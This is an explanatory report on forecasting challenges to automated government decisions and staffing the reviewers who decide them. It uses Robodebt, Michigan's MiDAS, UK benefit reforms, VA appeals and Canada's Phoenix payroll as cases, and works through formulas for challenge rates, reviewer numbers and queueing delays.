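# Planning review and appeal capacity before scaling automated public decisions

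## How automated public decisions are challenged, and why review falls behind

Public agencies increasingly use software to decide matters such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, how much tax they owe, whether they must repay money, or whether they may build an extension. An automated decision is one about a person that software makes, or largely determines, using rules or a model. The person can usually contest it, and a human official must then open the file, collect evidence and decide again.

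Once decision software is running, each extra decision costs an agency almost nothing, so the agency can issue many times more of them. Reviewing a challenge still costs about as much as it did before automation, because a trained person has to read the papers. An agency that multiplies its decisions but keeps the same number of reviewers will eventually fall behind, and some people waiting for a review will be repaying money they do not owe.

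Officials can examine an automated decision at three points. In a pre-decision check, a person examines the software's output before it takes effect. In an internal review, the agency that made a contested decision considers it afresh. In an external appeal, a tribunal, court or other body outside the deciding office hears the challenge. Pre-decision checks take staff time on every decision, while review and appeal take it only on contested ones, so agencies usually give up the checks when they automate. Review capacity is the number of challenges that trained reviewers can properly decide in a given period. The backlog consists of the challenges still awaiting a decision.

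### A limit that nobody planned

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits through a programme called Centrelink, used an increasingly automated process to demand repayments from current and former recipients. Journalists called it Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported on it in July 2023.

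The department had long compared the fortnightly earnings that recipients reported to it with the annual pay that employers reported to the tax office. If the totals differed, the department might have overpaid the recipient. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation of complaints about the scheme, reported that these comparisons produced roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000, leaving the rest because manual investigation cost too much.

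The work was slow because compliance officers checked every debt before making a decision. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, written from inside the Ombudsman's office by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, describes the process. An officer first asked the person for payslips. If these did not settle the matter, the officer generally used legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer, and typed each fortnight's pay into a calculation tool.

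The figure of 20,000 was the number of files officers could get through, and nobody had chosen it as a safe limit. But it capped the number of debts, and so the number of people who might dispute one. It also meant the department pursued only the cases it found most suspicious. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), these 20,000 files had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money. An agency that removes such a cap moves on to lower-ranked cases, where an innocent explanation is more likely.

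The department's manual process had handled about 20,000 cases a year. From September 2016 its system generated about 20,000 letters a week, and the department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, about 39 times the earlier annual figure.

### Averaging, and who had to prove what

To work at that volume the department had to do without the officer who wrote to employers. It replaced the officer with a division.

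A letter directed the person to a website to confirm the annual income their employer had reported. If the person did not respond, left gaps or agreed with the total, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the reported employment period, which was often the whole year. It then compared each averaged fortnight with the income the person had declared at the time, and raised a debt where the average was too high for the benefit paid.

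A person who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, has earned A$26,000 over the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each one, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and was entitled to help. Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income, so the calculation did not measure what the law required. Ms H was among the complainants whose cases Glenn investigated. She had told Centrelink when she claimed that she had left her job in November 2010, but her employer's report covered the full financial year. The software raised a debt of A$5,874.53, which the department later reduced to zero.

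Officers stopped using their powers to get payroll records, so both the burden of proof and the work of finding the records shifted to the person, for periods up to six years back. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. Meers and colleagues call the decision to accept averaged data "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to search for fortnightly figures.

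Many people never tried to meet the burden. The department sent letters to the last address it held, which for a former recipient could be years out of date. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging. If such a debt is wrong and nobody contests it, it remains an unchallenged error that is never reviewed.

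### One debt, from data match to appeal

Ms D, another complainant in Glenn's investigation, did contest her debt. She had worked casually for three employers in 2014–15 while receiving unemployment benefit at varying rates. On 29 September 2016 she received a letter about a discrepancy. She had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter them on the website. She therefore accepted the tax office's figures and received a debt of A$2,203.24.

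A compliance officer contacted her on 31 October to explain it. On 3 November she asked online for a reassessment. By her account, a text message arrived at two the next morning saying that the original decision stood; the hour suggests that no official had looked at her request. She took her payslips to a service centre, where staff scanned them and walked her through the website. On 14 November she asked again. A specialist recalculated the debt from the payslips and cut it to A$332.21, and on 8 December an authorised review officer, who conducts internal reviews, agreed. Ms D still did not understand the result, and in January she complained to the Ombudsman, whose staff investigated.

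Software produced this one decision in moments, but it took up the time of Ms D and officials in at least five roles. The table shows how the work was distributed before and after automation.

| Step | Manual process | Online system, 2016 | Who bore the cost online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data match | Software compares the records | The same | Department, very little per case |
| Evidence of fortnightly pay | Officer asks the person, then the employer | The person looks for payslips | The person |
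| Calculation and notice | Officer | Software, with an officer for exceptions | Department, very little per case |
| Enquiry | Officer on the case | Phone lines and service centres | Department, and the person who waits |
| Internal review | Review officer | Review officer | Department |
| External appeal | Tribunal | Tribunal | Tribunal, department and the person |

Automation transformed the upper half of the table and left the last two rows as they were.

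### The arithmetic of the imbalance

A short formula makes the problem easier to see. Let *N* be the number of decisions in a year, *a* the staff hours that go into issuing one, *c* the challenge rate (the share of decisions that the people affected contest) and *h* the staff hours that one review takes. Then

total staff hours = *N* × (*a* + *c* × *h*).

With a fixed staff, a large *a* keeps *N* small. Automation pushes *a* towards zero but doesn't change *h*, so the remaining work is *N* × *c* × *h*, which grows in proportion to volume.

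Glenn reports a 2 per cent appeal rate in the department's pilot. Suppose, for illustration, that the same share of all interventions leads to an appeal, that a manual investigation takes ten hours and that a review takes five. At 20,000 cases a year, officers spend 200,000 hours investigating, and reviewers spend 2,000 hours on 400 appeals. At 783,000 automated cases, officers spend no time investigating, but reviewers need 78,300 hours for 15,660 appeals. The department's total staff time falls by more than half, while its review team's workload grows about 39-fold.

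On these numbers, the department could easily pay for the extra reviewers with what it saved on investigators, but it has to decide to hire them before the challenges arrive. In Robodebt, the predicted savings depended on keeping people away from staff.

The formula also leaves out all the work short of an appeal, and in practice there is a lot of it. The first letters did not carry the compliance team's phone number, so people rang the general lines and waited. Glenn concluded that the department had underestimated how many people would need help by telephone or from an officer. Formal complaints to the department stayed below 1 per cent of letters sent, but approaches to the Ombudsman about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. When an agency does not staff for this work, other organisations tend to end up doing it, and legal aid offices and community legal centres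 also took on some of it.

### What the tribunal found, and how the scheme ended

People who lost at internal review could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent federal body. According to The Canberra Times' *like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that debts calculated by averaging were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The department neither appealed the adverse decisions of 2017 nor followed them. It kept averaging, so each new appellant had to win the same argument from the beginning.

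Very few compliance reviews led to a tribunal decision. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) add up to about 1.15 million reviews of recipients' past income under the successive online versions of the scheme. The 545 tribunal decisions amount to fewer than one for every 2,000 reviews.

The legality of income averaging was not settled until 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that the Solicitor-General advised the government that September that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security legislation. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late in the year, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged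 income. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

This outcome affects how far readers can rely on Glenn. He concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate given the information the department held, but the later findings superseded that view. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Glenn's volume figures and case histories do not depend on the legal point and remain useful.

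Robodebt is also limited as evidence about review capacity, because more reviewers would have corrected more debts, and sooner, but could not have made income averaging lawful. The public paid for both the inadequate review and the unlawful method. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for government services in 2023, quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that running, suspending and winding back the scheme cost about A$971 million, or A$565 million after savings.

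### Simple rules, contractors and the same queue

Robodebt's central calculation can be done on paper, and in the first year staff did it by hand. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists a manual programme as the scheme's first version, and Glenn describes officers averaging tax data themselves in a batch of 100,000 cases before the website existed. Several of the best-documented failures of this kind involve fixed rules like Robodebt's, or private contractors who check claims in bulk, without machine learning.

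The capacity problem is the same whether or not a neural network makes the decisions, because the load on reviewers depends on how many decisions people contest and how much evidence each case needs. Correcting Ms D's debt of A$2,203.24 required her payslips and someone competent to read them, and would have required both if a neural network had calculated it. A model that officials cannot explain may add hours to a review and seems unlikely to save any.

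The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that everyone affected by an automated decision should have a clear path to review, but none of its 57 recommendations deals with how many reviewers this would require. For years, the cost of staff had incidentally limited the volume of decisions. Four safeguards, which appear in various inquiries and official guidance, would let an agency limit it deliberately. Before launch, the agency can make a load forecast, an estimate of how many challenges will arrive, when and where. It can staff review in proportion to that load. It can raise volume in stages, with a gate, or condition it must meet, before each increase. It can also commit to a backlog-triggered pause, a rule that stops or slows new automated decisions once the backlog or the wait passes a set level.

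## Forecasting how many decisions will be challenged

An agency can estimate how many challenges it will receive from four numbers. Two describe the decisions: the volume, *N*, and the error rate, *e*, which is the share that are wrong. The other two describe how people respond. As a rule people contest wrong decisions more often than right ones, so the estimate needs a challenge rate for each group: *w* for wrong decisions and *r* for right ones. Then

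challenges = *N* × (*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *r*).

The part in brackets is the overall challenge rate, *c* in the earlier formula for staff hours. To estimate external appeals, the agency multiplies the number of challenges by the share that go on to a tribunal or court.

A fictional agency issues 10,000 automated decisions a week, of which 500, or 5 per cent, are wrong. If 30 per cent of the people with a wrong decision contest it, the agency receives 150 challenges. If 3 per cent of the 9,500 people with a correct decision also contest it, the agency receives another 285. That makes 435 challenges to review each week, or about 22,600 a year. If one challenger in ten goes on to appeal to a tribunal, the tribunal receives about 44 cases a week.

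Roughly two-thirds of these challenges concern decisions that were right, so *r* affects the predicted workload most. An extra percentage point on *r* adds 95 challenges a week, while an extra point on *w* adds five. But the harm comes from the wrong decisions. Reviewers who made no mistakes would overturn 150 of the 435 contested decisions, or 34 per cent. Another 350 wrong decisions would stand each week because nobody contested them.

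### Few appeals can go with many errors

Managers see the number of challenges and the overturn rate, but these are a poor guide to how many errors go unchallenged, which managers do not see. The table shows the fictional agency with different rates, assuming throughout that it makes 10,000 decisions a week and has reviewers who make no mistakes.

| Case | Error rate | Wrong decisions contested | Right decisions contested | Challenges a week | Overturn rate | Unchallenged errors a week |
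|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 30% | 3% | 435 | 34% | 350 |
| Challenging becomes harder | 5% | 10% | 1% | 145 | 34% | 450 |
| Harder, and errors double | 10% | 10% | 1% | 190 | 53% | 900 |
| Fewer people contest right decisions | 5% | 30% | 1% | 245 | 61% | 350 |

In the second case, the agency may have hidden its phone number or shortened the deadline. Challenges fall by two-thirds and the overturn rate doesn't change, so a manager could report an improvement even though 100 more people that week were left with a wrong decision. In the third case, the agency makes twice as many mistakes as at the start but receives fewer than half as many challenges. In the last case, the overturn rate rises from 34 to 61 per cent with no change in accuracy.

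Complaint figures for Robodebt had the same weakness. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the scheme's online debts in the five months to the end of March 2017. According to Glenn, the department sent debt notices under the online system to 126,571 people in 2016. Although the periods differ, only a tiny fraction of those people complained to the Ombudsman. The government later cancelled every debt that was based on averaging.

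Some people with a wrong debt did not know there was anything to contest. Mr S, a casual security guard, saw that the tax office's annual figure for his income was correct and accepted it online. He did not know that the software would average it, and he received a debt of A$3,777.43. He eventually disputed the debt, although one of the businesses he had worked for had closed and he had no payslips, and the department reduced it to zero. Anyone who accepted a figure in the same way and then paid would appear in the statistics as having no objection to the debt.

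### Michigan's fraud findings

The US state of Michigan made more serious accusations using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the state's unemployment agency accused innocent people of fraud and fined them tens of thousands of dollars. The state's Auditor General found in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them. People who don't know why they were accused can hardly judge whether to contest the accusation or what evidence to send, so poor notices lower *w*.

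In autumn 2015 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that its employees would begin to double-check the software's findings. It also reviewed its earlier fraud decisions and reversed some of them. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published by the agency, breaks down the reasons for the reversals. One was that there had been no overpayment, without which a fraud decision cannot stand. Only 0.5 per cent of the reversals were in cases that the state's hearing system, which decides appeals, had returned for reconsideration.

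That is one reversal in 200. Some of the other people may have protested to the agency without getting a hearing, so the figure does not measure how many kept silent. But an official who relied on the appeal body to catch bad fraud findings would have learned of very few of them. The agency found the rest when it reopened the files.

Refunds are a poor measure too. The agency owed money back in 13 per cent of the reversed fraud cases and had paid out US$722,093. In many cases it had never collected any of the penalty. Counting refunds would have missed the other 87 per cent of reversed findings, as well as the other effects of a fraud finding on the people accused.

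### Estimating the rates

Appeals cannot supply the error rate, so an agency has to estimate it by having skilled staff redo a random sample of decisions, whether or not they were contested. Glenn suggested a similar check for Robodebt. He asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts its system was likely to overstate or understate, and it said it had not. He proposed that it test a sizeable sample, including people who never answered the first letter.

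He also corrected the use of a figure of about 20 per cent that had circulated as the scheme's error rate. It was the share of discrepancies that ended without a debt once the person had explained them, so it could not include people who had a good explanation but never gave it.

A modest sample leaves wide uncertainty. If the fictional agency rechecks 400 decisions and finds 20 wrong, its best estimate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 3 and 7 per cent. Once a pilot has produced some challenges, the agency can work out *w* by dividing the number of decisions that reviewers overturn by the estimated number that were wrong:

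*w* = 150 ÷ 500 = 30 per cent.

If the error rate were 3 per cent, there would be only 300 wrong decisions a week, *w* would be 50 per cent, and 150 errors would go unchallenged. If it were 7 per cent, *w* would be about 21 per cent and 550 errors would go unchallenged. The workload in the pilot is the same in both cases, so a forecast can be about right on the number of reviewers needed while the number of unchallenged errors remains very uncertain. The calculation also assumes that reviewers reach the right answer, and it understates *w* if they uphold some wrong decisions.

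The agency must also decide what counts as a wrong decision. American states face this question before work requirements take effect in 2027 for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Someone may work enough hours but fail to document them, and then lose cover even though the state followed its procedure correctly. A forecaster who counts only software faults as errors will classify that decision as correct and assume the person is unlikely to appeal, but I think most people in that position would consider the decision wrong.

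Before running a pilot, the agency can use challenge rates from other decisions, provided they are similar enough. In Robodebt's pilot, 2 per cent of people appealed. When Britain introduced a stricter test for sickness benefits, about 40 per cent of the people it found fit for work had an appeal heard, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *To require consideration of revision before appeal* (2011). The two figures measure slightly different things, but a forecaster who used the first to predict the second would have underestimated it by a factor of about twenty.

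### The Justice Impact Test

British government departments already have to make part of this forecast. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Impact Test* (2018) sets out how a department must estimate a new policy's effect on the courts, tribunals and related services in England and Wales. The ministry's web page for the form, *Justice impact test* (2016), describes the test as mandatory.

A department first asks whether its policy could raise or lower the number of cases in the courts or tribunals, and whether it will change how they deal with cases. If either answer is yes, the test applies, however small the change. A department that expects a minimal effect must still provide evidence and get the ministry's agreement.

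The department should submit the form once the policy is broadly final, and ideally before its ministers ask a Cabinet committee for clearance. The letter seeking clearance should state that the department has completed the test and agreed how to manage any extra costs. Justice and Treasury ministers take the forecast into account when they decide whether to clear the proposal.

The form must include all available information on volumes and explain the method behind any estimate. The department should consider whether the policy will lead to more applications to tribunals, longer or more complex cases, new rights of appeal, or a need to recruit and train judges. It should also consider whether disputes between individuals and public bodies will become more likely. The department should consult its own analysts first. The ministry's analysts can also help, but they may take up to eight weeks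 to answer a data request.

After submitting the form, the department should allow another eight weeks for officials across the ministry to consider the effect on their own areas. The ministry then gives its final assessment and advises on how to manage the costs. It presumes that the department behind the policy will pay any additional cost to the justice system, following the Treasury's budgeting rules on what the guidance calls the "polluter pays" principle.

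New appeal rights take much longer to prepare. The Tribunal Procedure Committee's *New appeal rights or changes to functions of the tribunal* gives twelve to fifteen months as the usual time between a proposal and the new procedure rules. Departments must also consult the committee when they plan to change the functions of a body whose decisions people can challenge in a tribunal. An agency that doesn't consider appeals until its software is ready may have to wait a year for the rules.

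The test has a large gap for planning review. It covers legal aid, courts, tribunals, judges, prosecutors, prisons and probation, but not a department's own internal reviews. The fictional agency's form would have to account for the 44 cases a week that reach a tribunal, but not for the 435 internal reviews. The guidance also refers to policy proposals, especially changes in the law. An agency that automates its work under an existing law may not think it is making policy, even though the first question clearly fits a large rise in volume.

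The payment rule is meant to make departments care about the appeals they cause. *Lapse of Judgment?*, a report on disability benefits by the think tank Policy Exchange, argues that accountability is split between the Department for Work and Pensions, the Ministry of Justice and the Treasury, which has weakened the incentive to improve decisions. That incentive could be weak despite the rule, since a department that agrees to pay for the appeals it predicts has no obvious reason to predict many, and the guidance doesn't describe any later comparison of the forecast with the number of cases that arrive.

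### A reform without a number

The stricter sickness benefit test shows how much such a forecast can matter. In October 2008, Employment and Support Allowance replaced older incapacity benefits for new claimants. Almost two-thirds of the people assessed for it were found fit for work and so ineligible. The change did not involve automation, but it produced many more adverse decisions in a short time, as automation can.

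Tribunals received 339,200 appeals about social security and child support in 2009–10, 40 per cent more than the year before. The number waiting for a hearing rose from 66,400 to 138,800. The share of appeals that had a first hearing within 14 weeks fell from 78 per cent in 2008–09 to 59 per cent a year later. The Department for Work and Pensions attributed much of the increase to the new benefit.

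It responded by making people ask for an internal review, known as mandatory reconsideration, before they could appeal. The department published no forecast of the effect to compare with what followed. It wrote that it could not quantify the continuing costs and benefits with any certainty, and promised more detailed analysis when it drew up the regulations. It marked the justice system "NO" on its checklist of impacts, although it predicted fewer tribunal cases in the same document.

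The department had enough evidence for a rough range, although much depended on those regulations. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, had calculated that earlier reforms to the review process cut appeals by 15 to 20 per cent. In a recent trial, officials telephoned people who were appealing about the new benefit, explained the decision and looked at any further evidence. Fifteen per cent of the appellants then withdrew or had the decision revised. The same effect on the 126,800 appeals about that benefit in 2009–10 would have meant about 19,000 fewer tribunal cases. This estimate is crude, because a phone call is not the same as a compulsory extra stage, but someone could have checked it later.

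A fall in appeals would also have been ambiguous. The department hoped that some people would accept the reviewed decision as fair, but it recognised that having to apply twice might deter others and that the number of internal reviews might rise. When someone with a good case gives up after the first stage, the tribunal has one fewer appeal to hear, but the error in the decision goes unchallenged.

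The government introduced mandatory reconsideration in 2013. Under this process, a different decision maker in the Department for Work and Pensions looks at the case again, according to the department's *Letter after OQ to Peers* (2025). Much of the work on British benefit disputes therefore now happens at a stage that the Justice Impact Test does not cover.

### Benefit checks through banks

A much larger source of adverse decisions is coming. Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions can require banks to search their records for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of ineligibility. One such sign is savings above £16,000, the usual limit for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The bank passes on the account holder's details, and officials investigate. A person makes any decision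 about entitlement, but the banks' software can produce a great many leads.

The previous government had planned much the same checks, and the Department for Work and Pensions' *Third Party Data Gathering* (2023) estimates their effects. In 2022 one bank searched about 713,000 accounts receiving three benefits and found roughly 60,000 that might breach the savings limit and 3,000 that might breach the rules on time abroad. In an earlier exercise with another bank, investigations confirmed a problem in 58 per cent of the savings cases and 66 per cent of those about time abroad. The department warned that these rates were probably too high, since the sample came from reports of suspicious activity.

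It used such figures to estimate how many cases the checks would detect each year, multiplying the number of claimants by the share of accounts at risk, the share that officials would investigate and the share they would confirm. It then adjusted the result for changes in the number of claimants, a gradual rollout, people who would move money to avoid detection, and cases already caught in earlier years. The final forecast was £3.58 billion in savings and £420 million in departmental costs over ten years.

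The department also forecast the effect on the criminal courts. It expected 74,000 additional prosecutions over the ten years, 2,500 prison sentences and 23,000 legal aid applications. It also expected more appeals to the social security tribunal, but gives no number in that passage. It intended to send its forecast volumes to the Ministry of Justice for the Justice Impact Test. Elsewhere it counts appeals among the reasons for needing more staff, so it may well have had an internal estimate of them.

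The department had most of the inputs for a forecast of challenges. The number of cases that officials confirm is close to *N* in the load formula, because most of those cases should lead to a decision that somebody could contest. If 20,000 of the 60,000 accounts at that one bank ended in an adverse decision, each percentage point on the challenge rate would add 200 internal reviews. The department could have published a low and a high figure, as it did for savings.

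When Parliament considered the new bill in 2025, financial estimates were again easier to find than estimates of disputes. Andrew Western, a work and pensions minister, put the savings from the bank checks at around £950 million over the forecast period, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2025). In July his colleague Baroness Sherlock estimated, in *Letter from Baroness Sherlock to Viscount Younger* (2025), that 5,000 to 20,000 cases a year would reach the courts if a judge had to approve every order to take a debt directly from a bank account. She based this range on the experience of the tax authority and the child maintenance service. People can appeal to a tribunal against the terms of these orders, but she did not estimate how many would, or how many people would contest decisions that began with a bank check. Her range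 shows that the department can produce a usable forecast by analogy.

Outside review did not supply the missing appeals forecast. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews government impact assessments, rated the department's work fit for purpose in its opinion, *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025). That rating covers only the estimated cost to business and the effect on small firms, so the lack of an appeals forecast could not have lowered it. The committee did criticise the department for saying too little about how reclaiming money overpaid in error would affect the poorest people.

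Wrongly ending a family's award can have severe effects. The Child Poverty Action Group's briefing *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025) describes families who went months without payment before a reconsideration or an appeal found that the department had been wrong.

The department still has time to publish a figure. Sherlock expected a trial phase of about twelve months with a small number of banks before a gradual rollout. In January 2026, Western repeated a promise to update the impact assessment within twelve months of the bill becoming law (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The UK Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025* (2025) is dated 2 December 2025, so the update is due by early December 2026. The trial could supply the missing rates if the department follows each decision to the end of any appeal and rechecks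 a sample of uncontested decisions.

### Calls, late challenges and publicity

Even a good forecast of appeals covers only part of the demand. The load formula would count the case of Ms M, one of the complainants in Glenn's investigation, as a single challenge, but she contacted Centrelink at least eight times between October 2016 and January 2017 about a debt of A$533.33. She went online, visited an office, submitted documents and spoke to several officials, one of whom had her read out her payslips over the phone. By her account, another told her that the department had lost everything she had provided. In February she was still waiting for an internal review.

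Mr J would not appear in it. The department said he owed A$92.28, and he made three calls about the debt that lasted more than an hour and a half in total. He also went to a service centre, where the website kept crashing. The department dropped the debt after he told staff what he had earned.

These cases went badly enough to reach an ombudsman, so eight contacts is not the average. But the total is large even on mild assumptions. If each of the fictional agency's 435 weekly challengers makes three contacts, and one in ten of the people who do not challenge rings once, the agency will handle about 2,260 contacts a week. The department behind Robodebt underestimated this demand, even though the Ombudsman's office had warned in 2015 that moving services online often generates further contacts. The department recruited and redeployed staff, but Glenn thought it put too few on the phones.

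An agency's own records may understate this demand. The department had no record of two of the contacts that Ms M described, or of a call by another complainant, Mr R, though Glenn was satisfied that Mr R's call had taken place. Calls that cut out, or that staff never log, will be missing from the data used for the next forecast.

Challenges also arrive late. Ms B was overseas when her letters went to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. Ms G received her debt notice a few days before giving birth, and when she could deal with it properly five weeks later, the debt was already with collectors. Both debts fell by about four-fifths when officials looked at the evidence.

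Such delays make a new system look better than it is. Suppose that 20 per cent of the fictional agency's challenges arrive in the same four weeks as the decision, 50 per cent in the next four and 30 per cent in the four after that. Each four-week period's decisions eventually lead to 1,740 challenges, but the agency receives only 348 in the first period and 1,218 in the second, before reaching the full 1,740 in the third. A manager who judged the launch after four weeks would calculate a challenge rate below 1 per cent, when the real rate is 4.35 per cent.

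Publicity can then prompt many people to challenge old decisions at the same time. Mr R checked his online account in January 2017 because he had seen news coverage of the letters, and found two addressed to him whose deadlines had already passed. After half a year, the fictional agency has issued almost 249,000 decisions that nobody has contested, about 9,100 of them wrong. If a news report leads people to challenge 1 per cent of all these uncontested decisions, and the agency accepts late challenges, it receives nearly 2,500 on top of its usual load, which adds almost six weeks' work. A forecast needs a separate scenario for this surge because an average over quiet weeks won't include it.

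Chatbots that draft appeals could cause a more lasting rise in challenges. They can turn a decision letter into a plausible challenge in minutes, whether or not the decision was right. How far they will raise challenge rates is uncertain and probably varies a lot between programmes, so it makes more sense to test a range than a single figure. If chatbots raised *w* from 30 to 45 per cent and *r* from 3 to 6 per cent, the fictional agency would receive 795 challenges a week, 83 per cent more than before. Of the 360 additional challenges each week, 75 would come from people whose decisions were wrong and who would otherwise have let them stand. Because the overturn rate would fall to 28 per cent, officials might miss this and conclude that people were wasting their time.

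## Setting the number of reviewers

Once an agency has forecast its challenges, it can work out how many people it needs to review them:

reviewers = challenges a week × hours per review ÷ productive hours per reviewer a week.

Suppose the fictional agency's reviews take three hours on average, and each reviewer has 25 hours a week for them after leave, sickness, training and meetings. The 435 weekly challenges then take 1,305 hours, which would keep about 52 reviewers busy all the time. If the agency plans for reviewers to be busy only 85 per cent of the time, it needs about 61 (52 ÷ 0.85), each handling about seven challenges a week.

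The hours per review must be the mean across all reviews, including the slow ones. If nine reviews in ten take two hours and the tenth takes twelve because an employer has closed or medical records conflict, the mean is three hours. A manager who asks staff how long a typical review takes will hear "two hours" and hire 41 reviewers instead of the 61 needed.

Reviews also create more work. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays compensation to former service members with disabilities. In its internal process, called a higher-level review, a more senior official re-examines the file. If the reviewer finds that VA failed to gather evidence it should have, VA opens a new claim to correct the mistake. Hennings (2026) notes in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* that the review and the new claim each have their own 125-day target, although the veteran experiences a single wait.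 VA's inspector general put the average combined wait at 196 days in *VA Developed Reporting Metrics for Appeals Modernization Act Decision Reviews* (2023). If the fictional agency spends two more hours correcting each of the 150 decisions its reviewers overturn every week, it needs another 14 people, or 75 in all.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Challenges arrive unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday cannot save those hours for the files that arrive on Thursday. For one reviewer working alone, queueing theory gives a simple result:

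average time in the system = average review time ÷ (1 − utilisation).

Time in the system is the number of productive hours between a challenge's arrival and its decision. Utilisation is the share of productive time spent on reviews. The formula assumes that challenges arrive at random, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that review times vary about as much as in the mix of two-hour and twelve-hour cases above.

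At 50 per cent utilisation, a three-hour review is finished on average six hours after the challenge arrives. The average rises to 20 hours at 85 per cent, 60 hours at 95 per cent, and 300 hours, or twelve weeks of productive time, at 99 per cent. At 100 per cent the backlog keeps growing, so the average has no limit.

Waits climb so steeply because reviewers can catch up only in their spare working hours. A reviewer who is normally 80 per cent busy has five spare hours a week and can clear 30 hours of extra work in six weeks. One who is 95 per cent busy has an hour and a quarter a week and needs 24 weeks, and another busy spell will probably come before then.

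A large team can be busier than a small one before long delays develop, provided that any reviewer can take any file. One reviewer in the example receives about eight challenges a week, and a random swing of three either way is normal. The whole team receives 435, and a normal swing is about 21, or 5 per cent. On the same assumptions, 53 reviewers would be busy 98.5 per cent of the time, but a challenge would wait only about three hours on average before a reviewer started it. If a lone reviewer were equally busy, a challenge would take about eight weeks on average from arrival to completion.

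An agency loses much of this advantage if it divides its reviewers by region, benefit or language, because each group then has its own small queue. VA shares claims among its offices through a national work queue. The veterans' organisation VFW (2026) calls this queue imperfect but says it helps to avoid regional surges.

People often challenge decisions for a shared reason, but the calculation behind these figures treats each challenge as an independent event. It may therefore be wrong to conclude from the figures that 53 reviewers are enough and the other eight are unnecessary. In the earlier scenario, a news report led people to contest 1 per cent of the previously uncontested decisions from half a year, which added nearly 2,500 challenges. The table shows how long teams of different sizes would take to clear them while keeping up with their usual work.

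| Reviewers | Share of time busy in a normal week | Challenges they can decide a week | Spare capacity a week | Time to clear the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 98% | 442 | 7 | About seven years |
| 57 | 92% | 475 | 40 | 62 weeks |
| 61 | 86% | 508 | 73 | 34 weeks |
| 70 | 75% | 583 | 148 | 17 weeks |

Even with 61 reviewers, recovery would take eight months. An agency that wants to recover sooner needs a larger team or a reserve of trained people it can call in from other work. The 85 per cent figure is a planning choice, and an agency should test it against the surges it expects.

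Governments cause some surges themselves. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), by the chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, the US federal auditor, gives an example from VA's initial claims. In August 2010, VA began to presume that certain diseases were connected to veterans' exposure during service to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War. It then had to decide 260,000 new and previously denied claims.

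Absence has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The 25 productive hours already allow for average sickness and leave, but several people can fall ill at the same time. If six more reviewers than usual are away for four weeks, a team of 61 can still keep up, but a team of 53 falls 173 challenges behind and needs six months to recover. The smaller team also has no time to train new colleagues, so hiring slows it down at first.

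Reviewers can use their spare time to recheck uncontested decisions. The team of 61 has about 220 unused hours in an average week, enough to recheck 73 decisions. At that rate, it could in under six weeks complete the sample of 400 that the agency needs to estimate its error rate. Reviewers can drop this work as soon as challenges rise, but if managers fill the spare hours with duties that cannot wait, those hours won't be available for handling challenges.

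### Planned and actual productivity in Phoenix

In 2016 the Canadian government launched Phoenix, a payroll system for its 290,000 employees. Its planners made a mistake about staff productivity that an agency could easily repeat with reviewers, even though Phoenix did not decide claims from the public. Pay advisers corrected errors and entered changes such as promotions and parental leave. The government eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions in 46 departments and replaced them with 460 at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017).

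The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces the assumption behind the cut. The last column of the table shows the files per adviser multiplied by 460.

| | Pay files per adviser | Files that 460 advisers could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Average in departments before centralisation | 184 | 84,640 |
| Plan after centralisation | 200 | 92,000 |
| Plan after Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 |
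| Achieved in Miramichi by July 2015 | About 150 | 69,000 |

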